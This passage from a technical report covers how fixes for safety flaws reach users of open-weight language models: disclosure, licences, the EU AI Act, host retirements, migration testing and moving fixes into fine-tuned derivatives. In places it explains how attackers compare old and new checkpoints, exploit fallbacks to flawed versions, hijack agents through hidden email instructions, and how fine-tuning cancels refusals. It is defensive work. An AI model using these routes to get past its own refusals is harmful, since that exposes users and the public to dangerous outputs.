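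Delay also offers less protection than it seems to once the new weights are out, because attackers can run both versions and look for requests that only the old one answers. Robust Intelligence found its bypass by comparing two public models, and a developer should assume that others will do the same with an old checkpoint and its replacement.

The remaining option is to publish which versions are affected, the kind of harm and the success rates, but give the prompts only to hosts and outside testers who need them. For a flaw like the poison recipe, this seems the best permanent arrangement, and the trusted testers could check the developer's claim. For hijacking flaws, the developer should eventually publish enough for anyone to test their own agent. Otherwise small companies would have no way to check theirs, because they are unlikely to be on the list of trusted testers.

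### Licences that ask users to update

Before Google's original Gemma terms, the licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in October 2022, already had a clause on keeping up with new versions. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, includes the line "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." It also reserves the licensor's right to update the model electronically, but the licensor has no way to update a copy that someone has downloaded.

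Such a clause has some force against a large host, whose lawyers read licences and whose choice of model is public, but almost none against someone running the model on a laptop. "Reasonable efforts" is also vague enough that a company could probably decline an update that failed the company's own tests.

The clause has a more basic problem, which is that it requires the latest version even if that version is less safe. Under such terms, a user of R1-0528 would have had to make an effort to move to V3.1, which was easier to attack. A better clause would apply only when the developer publishes a notice of a serious flaw, and would give users time to test the replacement. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, does not require users to update.

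### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation up to date and give information to businesses that build on their models. Free and open-source models are exempt from much of this unless they pose "systemic risk", which is presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

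Small models fall far below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, with about 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 7 × 10^23,

or about one-fourteenth of the threshold. The model that someone is most likely to run on a laptop is therefore the least likely to come under the strictest rules.

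The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers keeping documentation current, monitoring models after release and handling serious incidents. Mistral, OpenAI and Google signed it that summer, but Meta declined. A developer that follows the code has good reason to investigate a flaw and record a new version, but the code does not require anyone with a downloaded copy to install that version.

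Under the Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its repository but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

### Deleting the old version: Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway took down its Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model's developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of pictures on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included more than 3,200 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

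Runway could not repair this with a corrected file or a filter, because the problem was in the model's training data. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Stability AI had already released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 with stricter filtering of sexual images, but many users disliked its results and stayed with 1.5.

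Many model users would not know whether a finding like Thiel's concerned them. Of the language model releases that Ajibode and colleagues studied, only 15.6% included information about training data in their repositories.

Runway's repository stayed up for another eight months, until the company removed it at the end of August 2024. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of research models it no longer actively maintained, and did not present it as a response to the training data.

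Programs that requested the model from Runway's address then failed, unless they already had it on disk. Unlike a banner, the deletion forced the operators of those programs to notice, but the error gave them no explanation or replacement. Runway had also removed the model's page. It could have deleted only the weights and left the card in place, with the reason for the withdrawal and a link to a safer model.

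Other people soon uploaded the same weights to Hugging Face under an account named after the model, with a note that they were not affiliated with Runway. The owner of a broken program could fix it by changing only the first half of the repository's name. People who had already downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, or one of the many image models fine-tuned from it, did not need to change anything.

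## Replacing an old version in a running system

When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, some operators only had to change an address to keep using the same weights. Moving to different weights takes longer, because the operator has to check that everything built around the model still works. Microsoft advises its customers to treat a model upgrade as a planned release.

Suppose a company runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers to help its engineers with calculations, and wants to move to R1-0528. It would usually go through these steps:

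1. Record exactly which model is running.
2. Read the developer's notice and decide how urgent the change is.
3. Run the company's own tests on both versions.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings, then test again.
5. Send part of the traffic to the new version.
6. Keep the old version ready in case of trouble.
7. Remove the old files.

### Finding out what is running

Besides the name "DeepSeek-R1", the company needs to record the repository, the revision and the hash of the weights, along with the chat template, the settings and the version of the software that runs the model. For a quantized copy, it should also record who made the copy, at what precision and when.

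Large companies may not know who uses which model. Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* includes a database query that lists the people still sending requests to a retired model on its service, with the number of requests. A company that runs models on its own servers can get the same list from its logs if they record the model version.

The notice helps the company decide how quickly to replace the model. If hidden instructions in an email can hijack an agent, the company should replace the model within days, even if it has tested the new version only fairly lightly. A jailbreak that produces a poison recipe matters much less when only the company's own engineers can use the model. DeepSeek named no security flaw in its notes for R1-0528, so a company running the older version would have had to judge the urgency itself.

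### Negative flips

A negative flip is a single case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the company tests both versions on 1,000 past questions, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version gains 90 correct answers and loses 40, for a net gain of 50. The same rise in accuracy could have come with no losses, or with as many as 150.

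Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image classifiers, divides the flips by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/800, or 5%.

One cause of flips is a narrow margin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), also about image classifiers, explains that when the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best one, a small shift can reverse their order.

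The company is better off keeping the old version, despite its lower score, if a lost answer does more than 90/40 = 2.25 times as much harm as a gained answer prevents. This is quite possible, because the engineers have learned which of R1's answers to double-check, and the 40 new errors may be among the answers they don't check. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) add in *MUSCLE* that people also learn to work around a model's usual mistakes. A different wrong answer can therefore cause trouble even on the 110 questions that both versions get wrong.

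The test set has to be fairly large. With 100 questions, the company would expect about 4 losses and 9 gains, but even if the two versions were equally good, 13 changed answers would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time.

It also helps to ask each question more than once when comparing versions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 points, but the new version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. In physics, it got worse on more questions than it improved on. Asking each question once missed 179 of 425 reliable changes and flagged 83 other changes that were probably noise. According to Cacioli, three runs per question are enough for fairly reliable results.

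Operators, like developers, can keep an archive of old failures. For regulated industries, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing against this archive automatically whenever the model or a prompt template changes, and documenting why the company accepted or rejected the new version.

### Changed output formats

A program that reads a model's output can fail even when the answer is correct. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of Claude models in which one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its results in extra metadata.

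Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much the format can matter. They put 900 questions to three hosted GPT models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. An operator would therefore have seen the decline mainly if their program required the exact format.

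It is therefore worth checking the program before blaming the new model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests putting examples of the expected format in the prompt and making the program handle malformed output without crashing. Some software can also force the model to produce output in a valid format.

### Adjusting prompts and settings for R1-0528

DeepSeek changed its usage instructions between R1 and R1-0528. In the original model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *deepseek-ai/deepseek-r1*, DeepSeek tells users to avoid a system prompt and put all instructions in the user's message. It also recommends forcing every answer to begin with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, because R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning. The R1-0528 instructions, which NVIDIA reproduces, allow a system prompt and drop the forced opening.

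If the company changes only the weights, both workarounds will remain in its program. Instructions in the user's message should still work, though they may work better in a system prompt. The forced opening could cause more trouble, because the code that separates the reasoning from the answer may depend on it. If the program adds one marker and the model writes another, users could see the reasoning. Microsoft warns in its catalogue entry for R1-0528 that the reasoning may contain more harmful content than the final answer, and suggests hiding the reasoning.

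The company should also check its limit on answer length. R1 averaged 12,000 tokens per answer on competition mathematics questions, while R1-0528 averaged 23,000. A limit of 16,000 tokens would leave room for R1's average answer but cut off R1-0528's before it reached a conclusion, so the new version would seem worse at hard mathematics only because of the old setting. In its own tests, DeepSeek allowed 64,000 tokens for R1-0528, compared with 32,768 for R1.

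With answers nearly twice as long, the company would also need nearly twice as many servers for the same work, or its engineers would have to wait longer. Everyday questions need less reasoning than competition problems, so the company should first measure the difference in length on its own requests.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio adapts its prompts to a new model. Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats this until every test passes. It then runs a wider set of tests to check the rest of its work, because rewriting a prompt until it passes may fit it to the particular questions in the first set. The first migration took a couple of months. This routine cut the time to a couple of weeks, although some of the reduction may have come from experience.

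The choice of prompt can also affect how many negative flips a new version causes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When researchers changed the model but kept the prompt, the EXAM prompt led to many more negative flips than the UMBRELA prompt in nearly every model family.

### Switching over and keeping a way back

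Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, advises customers to compare the old and new versions on representative requests, then move traffic to the new one in stages while they watch errors, delays and costs. Suppose a customer's engineers send 5,000 requests a day and 10% go to the new version, R1-0528. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the customer needs to send R1-0528 about 3,000 requests, which takes six days, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

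When the update fixes a serious flaw, moving this slowly leaves most users with the flawed version. The operator should then switch faster, or put a filter in front of the old version in the meantime. The operator also has to be careful with automatic fallbacks, because if the program retries refused requests on the old model, an attacker whose request is refused by the new version will get the old version's answer.

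Ollama lists its quantized copy of the full R1-0528 at 404 gigabytes, so keeping two models of that size takes about 800 gigabytes of disk, and running both at once takes roughly as much memory. The company should store R1's prompts and settings with its weights, because the setup for R1-0528 may include a system prompt, which DeepSeek advises against for R1.

Going back to the old version also causes flips. In the example with 1,000 questions, the company would regain 40 correct answers but lose 90. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that undoing a successful upgrade can cause far more negative flips than the upgrade did. A minor complaint is therefore a poor reason to switch everyone back.

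After a few weeks without trouble, the company can delete the old weights, including any in caches and backups that its servers might restore. Otherwise a forgotten script could load the flawed version again. A company that may have to explain past decisions can keep one archived copy where no running program can reach it.

### Reducing negative flips

Operators can also try to train the new version to avoid mistakes on questions the old version answered correctly. Echterhoff and colleagues studied these mistakes in models that use an adapter for one task. When the base model changes, the operator has to train a new adapter, and some correct answers become wrong.

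They trained the new adapter further, with both the old and new task models as teachers. Where the adapter predicted the next token correctly, it learned to match the new model's probabilities, and where it was wrong, the old model's.

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, 10.3% of all answers on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, went from right to wrong. The extra training cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. On school mathematics, the share of such changes fell only from 8.5% to 7.6%. The method could also lower accuracy when the old model was weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and using it as a teacher lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy by 3 points.

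This method is risky when the update is a safety fix, because the flawed old model is one of the teachers. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that biases could carry over from the old model but did not test for this. An operator would have to leave out training examples related to the flaw and then repeat the safety tests.

Sheng and Lu ran both versions and sent the 10% of requests most likely to flip to the old one. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1, this caught 29.4% of the flips on a coding test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But the test had only 164 problems, so the net gain was about three answers. Two other examples showed no clear gain, because the old model also failed at requests the new one would have got right. After a safety fix, this arrangement would still send a tenth of all requests to the flawed model.

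### Reasons to stay on the old version

An operator may reasonably decide that an update isn't worth the work. If a specialist needs two minutes to mark each answer, testing a new version on 1,000 questions, three times each, takes 100 hours. DeepSeek's service went through five replacements for R1 in 2025, so testing them all would have taken 500 hours.

Skipping a version can also spare users some temporary losses. On the hard mathematics problems that Xu and Wu used, GPT-5.5 did reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on 6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on 15%. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%, so users who moved directly between those two versions would have seen fewer losses.

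Other operators have less choice, because a new generation may not fit on their machines or they may not be able to afford longer answers. A researcher halfway through a study needs the same model until the end. Some users prefer the old version's behaviour and may not care about higher scores on tasks they never do.

These are good reasons when the flaw can do little harm in that system. They are much weaker when strangers can send requests to the model, or when it can act on what it reads. An operator that stays on the old version should at least consider a filter, and set a date to review the decision.

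### When a host retires a version

People who rent a model eventually have to change versions because hosts stop offering old ones. Most hosts leave the customer to arrange the move. AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that migration "will not happen automatically", and DigitalOcean and Google Cloud also let requests for a retired model fail. These were the hosts' rules in late 2026.

| Host | Notice | What happens afterwards |
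|---|---|---|
| Together AI, for an "upgrade" | 3 days | The old name leads to the new version |
| Together AI, for a "new model" | 2 weeks | Customers have to switch to the new name themselves |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Requests return an error |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Programs that use the model stop working |
| Google Cloud, for R1-0528 | 3 months | Requests fail |
| AWS, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | Usually 6 months, otherwise 45 days | Requests fail |

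AWS may end a customer's access to an outgoing model if the customer hasn't used it for 15 days, so a job that runs once a month could stop working well before the final date.

Together AI's automatic switch is the fastest way to deliver a fix. It covers bug fixes and safety tuning if the model otherwise behaves much as before. The company's example is the move from DeepSeek-V3 to V3-0324. But if a safety change noticeably affects the answers, Together AI treats the result as a new model, and customers have to switch themselves. A large safety improvement may therefore reach fewer people than a small one. Three days also leaves customers very little time for testing, although they can keep the old version by renting a dedicated machine.

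Hosts retire models mainly for reasons other than flaws. Databricks, for example, considers a model's popularity, how much production work depends on it and whether a suitable replacement exists. It retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 on 5 November 2026, little more than three months after its release, but kept Llama 2 7B until February 2026, more than two and a half years after Meta released it. To replace Llama 3.1 405B, it recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, another company's model, which needs much more testing than a point release.

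A hosting company can even retire the newer version of a model before the older one. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire R1-0528 on 13 July and the original R1 on 13 August. Its customers would have the original for a month after losing the replacement, which CAISI had found more secure.

A model can also stay in use after a host retires it. Google Cloud retired R1-0528 and 15 other open models on 21 October 2026, and for each it listed running the model yourself as an alternative. A customer who does that no longer has a host that can force them to replace the model.

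### Tags that move and copies that never change

Ollama users download a model by its tag, a short name that points to a particular set of files. Ollama can point the tag at new files, but users who have the old ones keep them until they run the download command again.

After R1-0528 came out, Ollama changed which model its deepseek-r1 tag pointed to. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, noticed that the same command for the 8-billion-parameter model downloaded one that DeepSeek had made from Llama 3.1 8B one week and one made from Qwen3 8B the next. Ollama called this a minor version upgrade, but the base model and licence terms had changed. Two colleagues who installed it a week apart could get quite different answers while believing they had the same model.

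On its page, Ollama tells people with an older copy to run the command again, but someone who never returns to the page won't see the advice. People who want to know what they are getting can use a longer tag that names the version and precision. Willison used one to choose an 8-bit copy of 8.9 gigabytes, while the short tag pointed to a 4-bit copy of 5.2 gigabytes.

A pinned revision or an offline copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. When the AI company SambaNova announced that it would remove R1-0528 and Llama 3.1 8B from its hosted service around 31 March 2026, Coby (2026) said in *March 26* that customers with their own SambaNova systems could still run both. Those customers avoided a forced migration, but they also had no deadline to make them look for a newer version, so they would need to set their own reminder.

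## Carrying a fix over to fine-tuned models

An operator who runs a developer's unmodified checkpoint can replace it with the new one. The company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its customer letters would lose its fine-tuning if it did this, so it would have to find a way to combine that fine-tuning with Meta's fix.

### Why a derivative does not receive the fix

Think of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, and call the old base model B0. The developer's repair changes each number a little. If u is the list of those changes, the new base is

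B1 = B0 + u.

The company's fine-tuning also changed B0, by a different list d, so its derivative is

F0 = B0 + d.

A diff vector is the weights of one checkpoint minus those of another with the same architecture. The diff vector u = B1 − B0 is the update from the original base model to the fixed one, and d = F0 − B0 is the change made by fine-tuning the original. Since F0 = B0 + d, publishing B1 does not change F0, which keeps any flaw it inherited from B0.

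The simplest way to get both changes is to add them:

B1 + d = B0 + u + d = F0 + u.

The company gets the same weights whether it adds its own fine-tuning to the new base or the developer's repair to its own model. For example, if one weight is 0.40 in the original base B0, 0.43 in the new base B1 and 0.38 in the company's model F0, the repair u is +0.03, the fine-tuning d is −0.02, and the combined weight is 0.41. If the company trained an adapter, d is already in a separate file, which the company can load on top of B1. For a quantized copy, d is only rounding error, so its maker can ignore d and quantize B1.

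The sum is easy to calculate, but nobody trained the resulting model, and it may not behave as either side intended. Suppose a model refuses the poison request only if its refusal score is above 0.5. The old base scores 0.2, the repair adds 0.6, and the company's fine-tuning subtracts 0.5, so the resulting model scores 0.3 and does not refuse.

| Model | Score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Old base, B0 | 0.2 | No |
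| New base, B1 = B0 + u | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | Yes |
| Old derivative, F0 = B0 + d | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | No |
| New base with the old fine-tuning, B1 + d | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | No |

The new base passes, but the transferred fine-tuning cancels the fix, so the company's model would still give out the recipe. The transfer would have worked if the fine-tuning had lowered the score by less than 0.3. Adding only half of d would also work, with a score of 0.55, but the model would probably write worse letters.

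In a real model, only the weights add up like this. The behaviour doesn't, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. The company therefore can't calculate the combined model's score from the scores of the other models, so it has to build the combined model and test it.

### What derivatives inherit and what they lose

Two facts about derivatives decide how much this matters: whether a base model's weaknesses survive fine-tuning, and whether fine-tuning weakens refusals.

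Weaknesses in a base model carry over to models fine-tuned from it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks discovered on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks discovered on unrelated models did. Chang and colleagues similarly found that models that shared a pretraining run largely failed on the same prompts. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) add in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that inheritance runs only from parent to derivative, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. A flaw in Llama 3.1 8B is a reason to check all its derivatives, but a flaw introduced in training one derivative does not affect Llama.

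Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In one comparison in *RefusalGuard* (2026), the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67% after training on medical exam questions, and to between 60.5% and 65.5% after training on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports similar damage from fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless set of instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose to 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. When the researchers pruned some weights before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.036, 0.083 and 0.153, respectively. A developer may be able to build a repair that survives other people's fine-tuning, though the protection was weakest in the largest model.

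The damage fine-tuning does to a model's safety is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Safety scores differed even between checkpoints trained on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed. A company that repeats its fine-tuning can't assume that the new copy is as safe as the last one.

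These are laboratory models. *Safety Direction Adapter* includes an audit of published derivatives, comparing each with the tuned version of its base model. The table gives the average change in percentage points. Negative values mean the derivatives did worse.

| What the tests measured | Eight checkpoints from the Llama 3.2 1B family | Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
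| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama average is a little misleading because one of the eight models is Meta's pretrained checkpoint, which is not a derivative of the tuned model. It scored 17.5 points lower on safety. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, much less than one might expect from the laboratory results.

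Individual models varied far more than the averages. One Llama derivative was 14.2 points less safe than the tuned base, and another was 6.2 points safer. A derivative whose maker had set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while one trained to call functions lost 5.7. Among the Qwen models, a function-calling derivative gained 18.5 points on safety but did 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, so it may have refused more requests overall.

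The auditors favoured well-documented models, and the ones they tested are very small, so the averages may not hold for the rest of Hugging Face. But the varied results are a good reason to test each derivative. Its description is a poor guide to its safety, and in the algebra above, d could easily be large enough to cancel a fix.

### Ways to carry the fix over

The owner of a derivative has several options, listed here roughly from the most to the least expensive.

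| Method | Data needed | Which new bases it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fine-tuning on B1 | The original examples with their answers | Any | The training weakens refusals again |
| Use the old derivative to teach B1 | Example inputs, without answers | Any | The old model passes on its flaw |
| Align the models, then add d | None, or a few labelled examples | Same architecture, trained separately | Most of the fine-tuning is lost |
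| Add d to B1 | None | Same architecture and closely related training | d cancels the fix or no longer works |

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the new base, B1, on the original data is the most reliable way to recover performance on the task, and it works even when B1 has a different architecture. Retraining one derivative usually takes a modest amount of compute. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about four hours on one data-centre processor for a typical adapter. At that rate, a service with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 processor-hours every time the base changed.

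The data can be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since the company may no longer have the letters it used for fine-tuning or permission to use them. Volunteers who built a derivative years ago may no longer have the files or be interested in updating the model.

Retraining can also weaken the model's refusals again. In the one-number example, if a second round of fine-tuning again lowered the score by 0.5, the score would end at 0.3, the same as in the transferred version. The company can reduce this risk by mixing safety examples into its training data. *You Snooze, You Lose* reported a far lower attack success rate for adapters trained that way. The company should also include the repaired request and several rewordings of it in the data.

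If the original training answers are gone but the inputs remain, the old fine-tuned model can supply new answers. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried this for small models that learn one person's preferences on a phone. Nineteen users had each tagged between 92 and 251 films with one of 15 labels. The phone ran the old personal model on the film descriptions, stored its predictions, and trained an adapter for the new base model to match them.

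This transfer maintained the old accuracy when the base moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, and came within 1.7 percentage points of the accuracy from retraining on the users' real tags. Using the new base with only a general film-tagging adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 points for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger. On one phone, the transfer for the larger model took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

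For a safety fix, this approach carries the same risk as the training method of Echterhoff and colleagues, because the new model is trained on the flawed old model's outputs. Outputs limited to 15 film tags can do little harm, but free-text answers from the old customer-letters assistant could train the new one to answer the poison request.

### Adding the old fine-tuning to the new base

Adding d to B1 requires no training or data, but B0 and B1 must have the same architecture so that every number in d has a matching weight. Even then, an adapter can load without an error message and still give worse answers, because d was trained to correct the numbers that flowed through B0, and the earlier layers of B1 produce slightly different numbers.

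Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Llama in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the weights of Meta's pretrained Llama 3 8B from those of its tuned version, which gave a diff vector containing all the changes from Meta's tuning. They then added this vector to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1.

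| Test | Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | With Llama 3's tuning added | Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

Adding weights together turned a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. The new model beat Meta's version on two tests but recovered only about a third of the improvement on competition mathematics. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) reports the same experiment with the 70-billion-parameter models, where the combined model averaged about 95% of the performance of Meta's tuned Llama 3.1.

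The method behind these impressive results can leave out a safety fix, because Meta teaches a model to refuse mainly during tuning. A model made by adding Llama 3's tuning to Llama 3.1 therefore has Llama 3's safety training. If Meta had fixed the poison answer in Llama 3.1's tuning, the combined model would not have the fix. To carry it over, the company has to measure both u and d from the tuned checkpoint, so that u includes the new safety training and d includes only the customer letters.

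Lin and colleagues also tried this arrangement by training the tuned Llama 3 8B further on Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish and adding each diff vector to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On a knowledge test, the new model's score rose from 27.6 to 32.3 in Malagasy and from 27.7 to 43.2 in Turkish, but fell slightly in Sinhala, from 33.0 to 32.3. The new Llama was already better in Sinhala than the old fine-tuned model, which had scored 29.0, so there was no improvement to carry over. It is worth comparing the new base with the old derivative first, because sometimes the new base can replace the derivative outright.

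Developers can also add a newer version's tuning to an older pretrained model. With the Llama 3.1 tuning added, the pretrained Llama 3 8B scored 44.7 on competition mathematics, compared with 28.8 for Meta's tuned Llama 3. Someone who has to keep an old pretrained model could get newer tuning this way, perhaps including its safety training.

### When addition fails

To test how far apart two versions can be for fine-tuning to transfer between them, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from Ai2's pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as separate versions and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 on school mathematics before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous checkpoint raised its score to 77.1, slightly better than the 75.5 from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from the earliest checkpoint lowered its score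 to 19.6.

Even when adding d fails, the resulting model can still be a useful starting point for training. Further training raised that last model from 19.6 to 78.6, higher than training from the plain checkpoint did. A company that has kept its data could therefore add d, then train for a shorter time.

An adapter can load on a new release of its base model and still work poorly. Chen and colleagues copied each user's film-tagging adapter from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the date-stamped update with the same architecture. Average accuracy was 7.2 points lower than with the old model, and 18 of the 19 users got worse results. Of the answers that the old personal models had got right, 23% became wrong. Adapter owners should therefore test their adapters again after a date-stamped update, even if the adapter still loads.

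One possible remedy is to change the strengths at which the old adapter and the update are combined. Xu and colleagues simulated an update by training Llama 3.1 8B further on general instructions, then tried to build a good adapter for the updated model from the old adapter and a compact form of the update. Accuracy on a news-sorting test was 35.6% with both at full strength and 77.2% with the old adapter multiplied by 1.9 and the update by 0.6. On MMLU, the best setting also strengthened the adapter and weakened the update.

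This is a large improvement in accuracy, but a company that chose these multipliers by task score alone could easily undo a repair. In the one-number example, multiplying d by 1.9 lowers the score of B1 + d from 0.3 to −0.15. A company looking for good multipliers has to run safety tests as well as test its own task.

### Aligning two models that were trained separately

If the developer trains the new base from scratch, its weights may not correspond to the old ones even when the architecture is identical, because a network's units have no natural order. Suppose unit 1 in a small, old image model responds to cats and unit 2 to dogs, but these roles are swapped in the new model. A diff vector that strengthens unit 1 makes the old model better at recognizing cats, but adding it to the new model strengthens the response to dogs.

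Re-basin reorders one model's units to match another's. Swapping two units doesn't change what a model does, as long as the next layer's weights are swapped too. The owner of a derivative can look for the reordering π that makes the old base most similar to the new base B1, then apply it to the diff vector d. The new derivative is B1 + π(d).

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, adapted this to transformers, the type of network that most language models use. Transformers divide some of their layers into heads that work in parallel, and mixing units from different heads breaks the model. The paper's method, TransFusion, therefore matches whole heads first, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units inside, and then reorders the units within each matched pair. The reordering has to be calculated only once for each pair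 of base models, so a developer could publish it with the new version for the makers of all derivatives to use.

The team tested TransFusion on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using two versions trained on different data. They fine-tuned the old version on satellite photographs, textures, traffic signs and house numbers. Adding the fine-tuning changes to the new version without alignment lowered its accuracy on all four, by as much as 22.0 percentage points on house numbers. With alignment, accuracy rose on all four, but by only 0.2 to 5.0 points. Adding the changes from the satellite-photo training without alignment also lowered accuracy on unrelated images by 16.2 points, and alignment almost eliminated that loss.

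*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, introduces GradFix, which uses a few labelled examples to decide which parts of d to keep. For each example, GradFix calculates the gradient on the new base, which shows whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It keeps d's change to a weight if the change goes in the direction that would reduce the error for most of the examples, and otherwise sets the change to zero.

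For instance, if d would raise three weights by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and the vote across the examples is to raise the first two and lower the third, GradFix keeps only the first two changes. To a first approximation, none of the remaining changes can increase the error on the examples. This guarantee holds only for small changes, so GradFix also multiplies them by a scaling factor.

Both studies used satellite photographs, with different pairs of base models. The figures show accuracy in percent.

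| Model | TransFusion study | GradFix study |
|---|---|---|
| New base alone | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| Old fine-tuning added as it is | 41.4 | 49.6 |
| After TransFusion alignment | 54.0 | 50.1 |
| After GradFix, with one labelled image per class | Not tested | 61.9 |
| New base fine-tuned on all the data | Not given | 98.7 |

TransFusion gained five points in its own study but less than one in the later study, so its benefit seems to depend on the pair of models. GradFix did better than training the new base on the same few images, which gave 56.6%, but far worse than full fine-tuning. On five language tasks with small T5 models and 50 labelled examples per class, the average was 42.1% for plain addition, 58.5% for GradFix and 89.4% for full fine-tuning.

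For now, alignment is a fallback for people who can't retrain. Both studies used models that classify images or short texts, so the results may not apply to a large conversational model.

Neither method works when the layers have changed. Qwen3.5 has fewer layers than Qwen3, and three-quarters of its attention layers are a new type, in which some parts of the adapter have no counterpart. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes how to transfer adapters between dissimilar models, such as Llama and Qwen, without data or training. Chen and colleagues tried a different published mapping from one Phi generation to the next, and it performed poorly.

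### Whether anyone has tested a safety fix

All three transfer studies report accuracy on tasks as their main results. Lin and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, science and instruction following, and the two studies by Rinaldi's group tested classification. None of these scores shows whether a repaired refusal still works after the transfer. A high score for instruction following could even be a sign of lost refusals, since a model that no longer refuses follows more instructions.

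GradFix could probably be adapted for safety. If its labelled examples included the poison request with a refusal as the correct answer, the vote would tend to filter out changes that work against the repair. But the same weights may also matter for writing letters, so the company might lose some of its fine-tuning. This is a guess, and the method's inventors did not test it.

Other researchers have tested safety directly by adding a safety change to the derivative, F0, instead of moving it to a new base. If s is a diff vector or small adapter that strengthens refusals, the repaired model is F0 + s.

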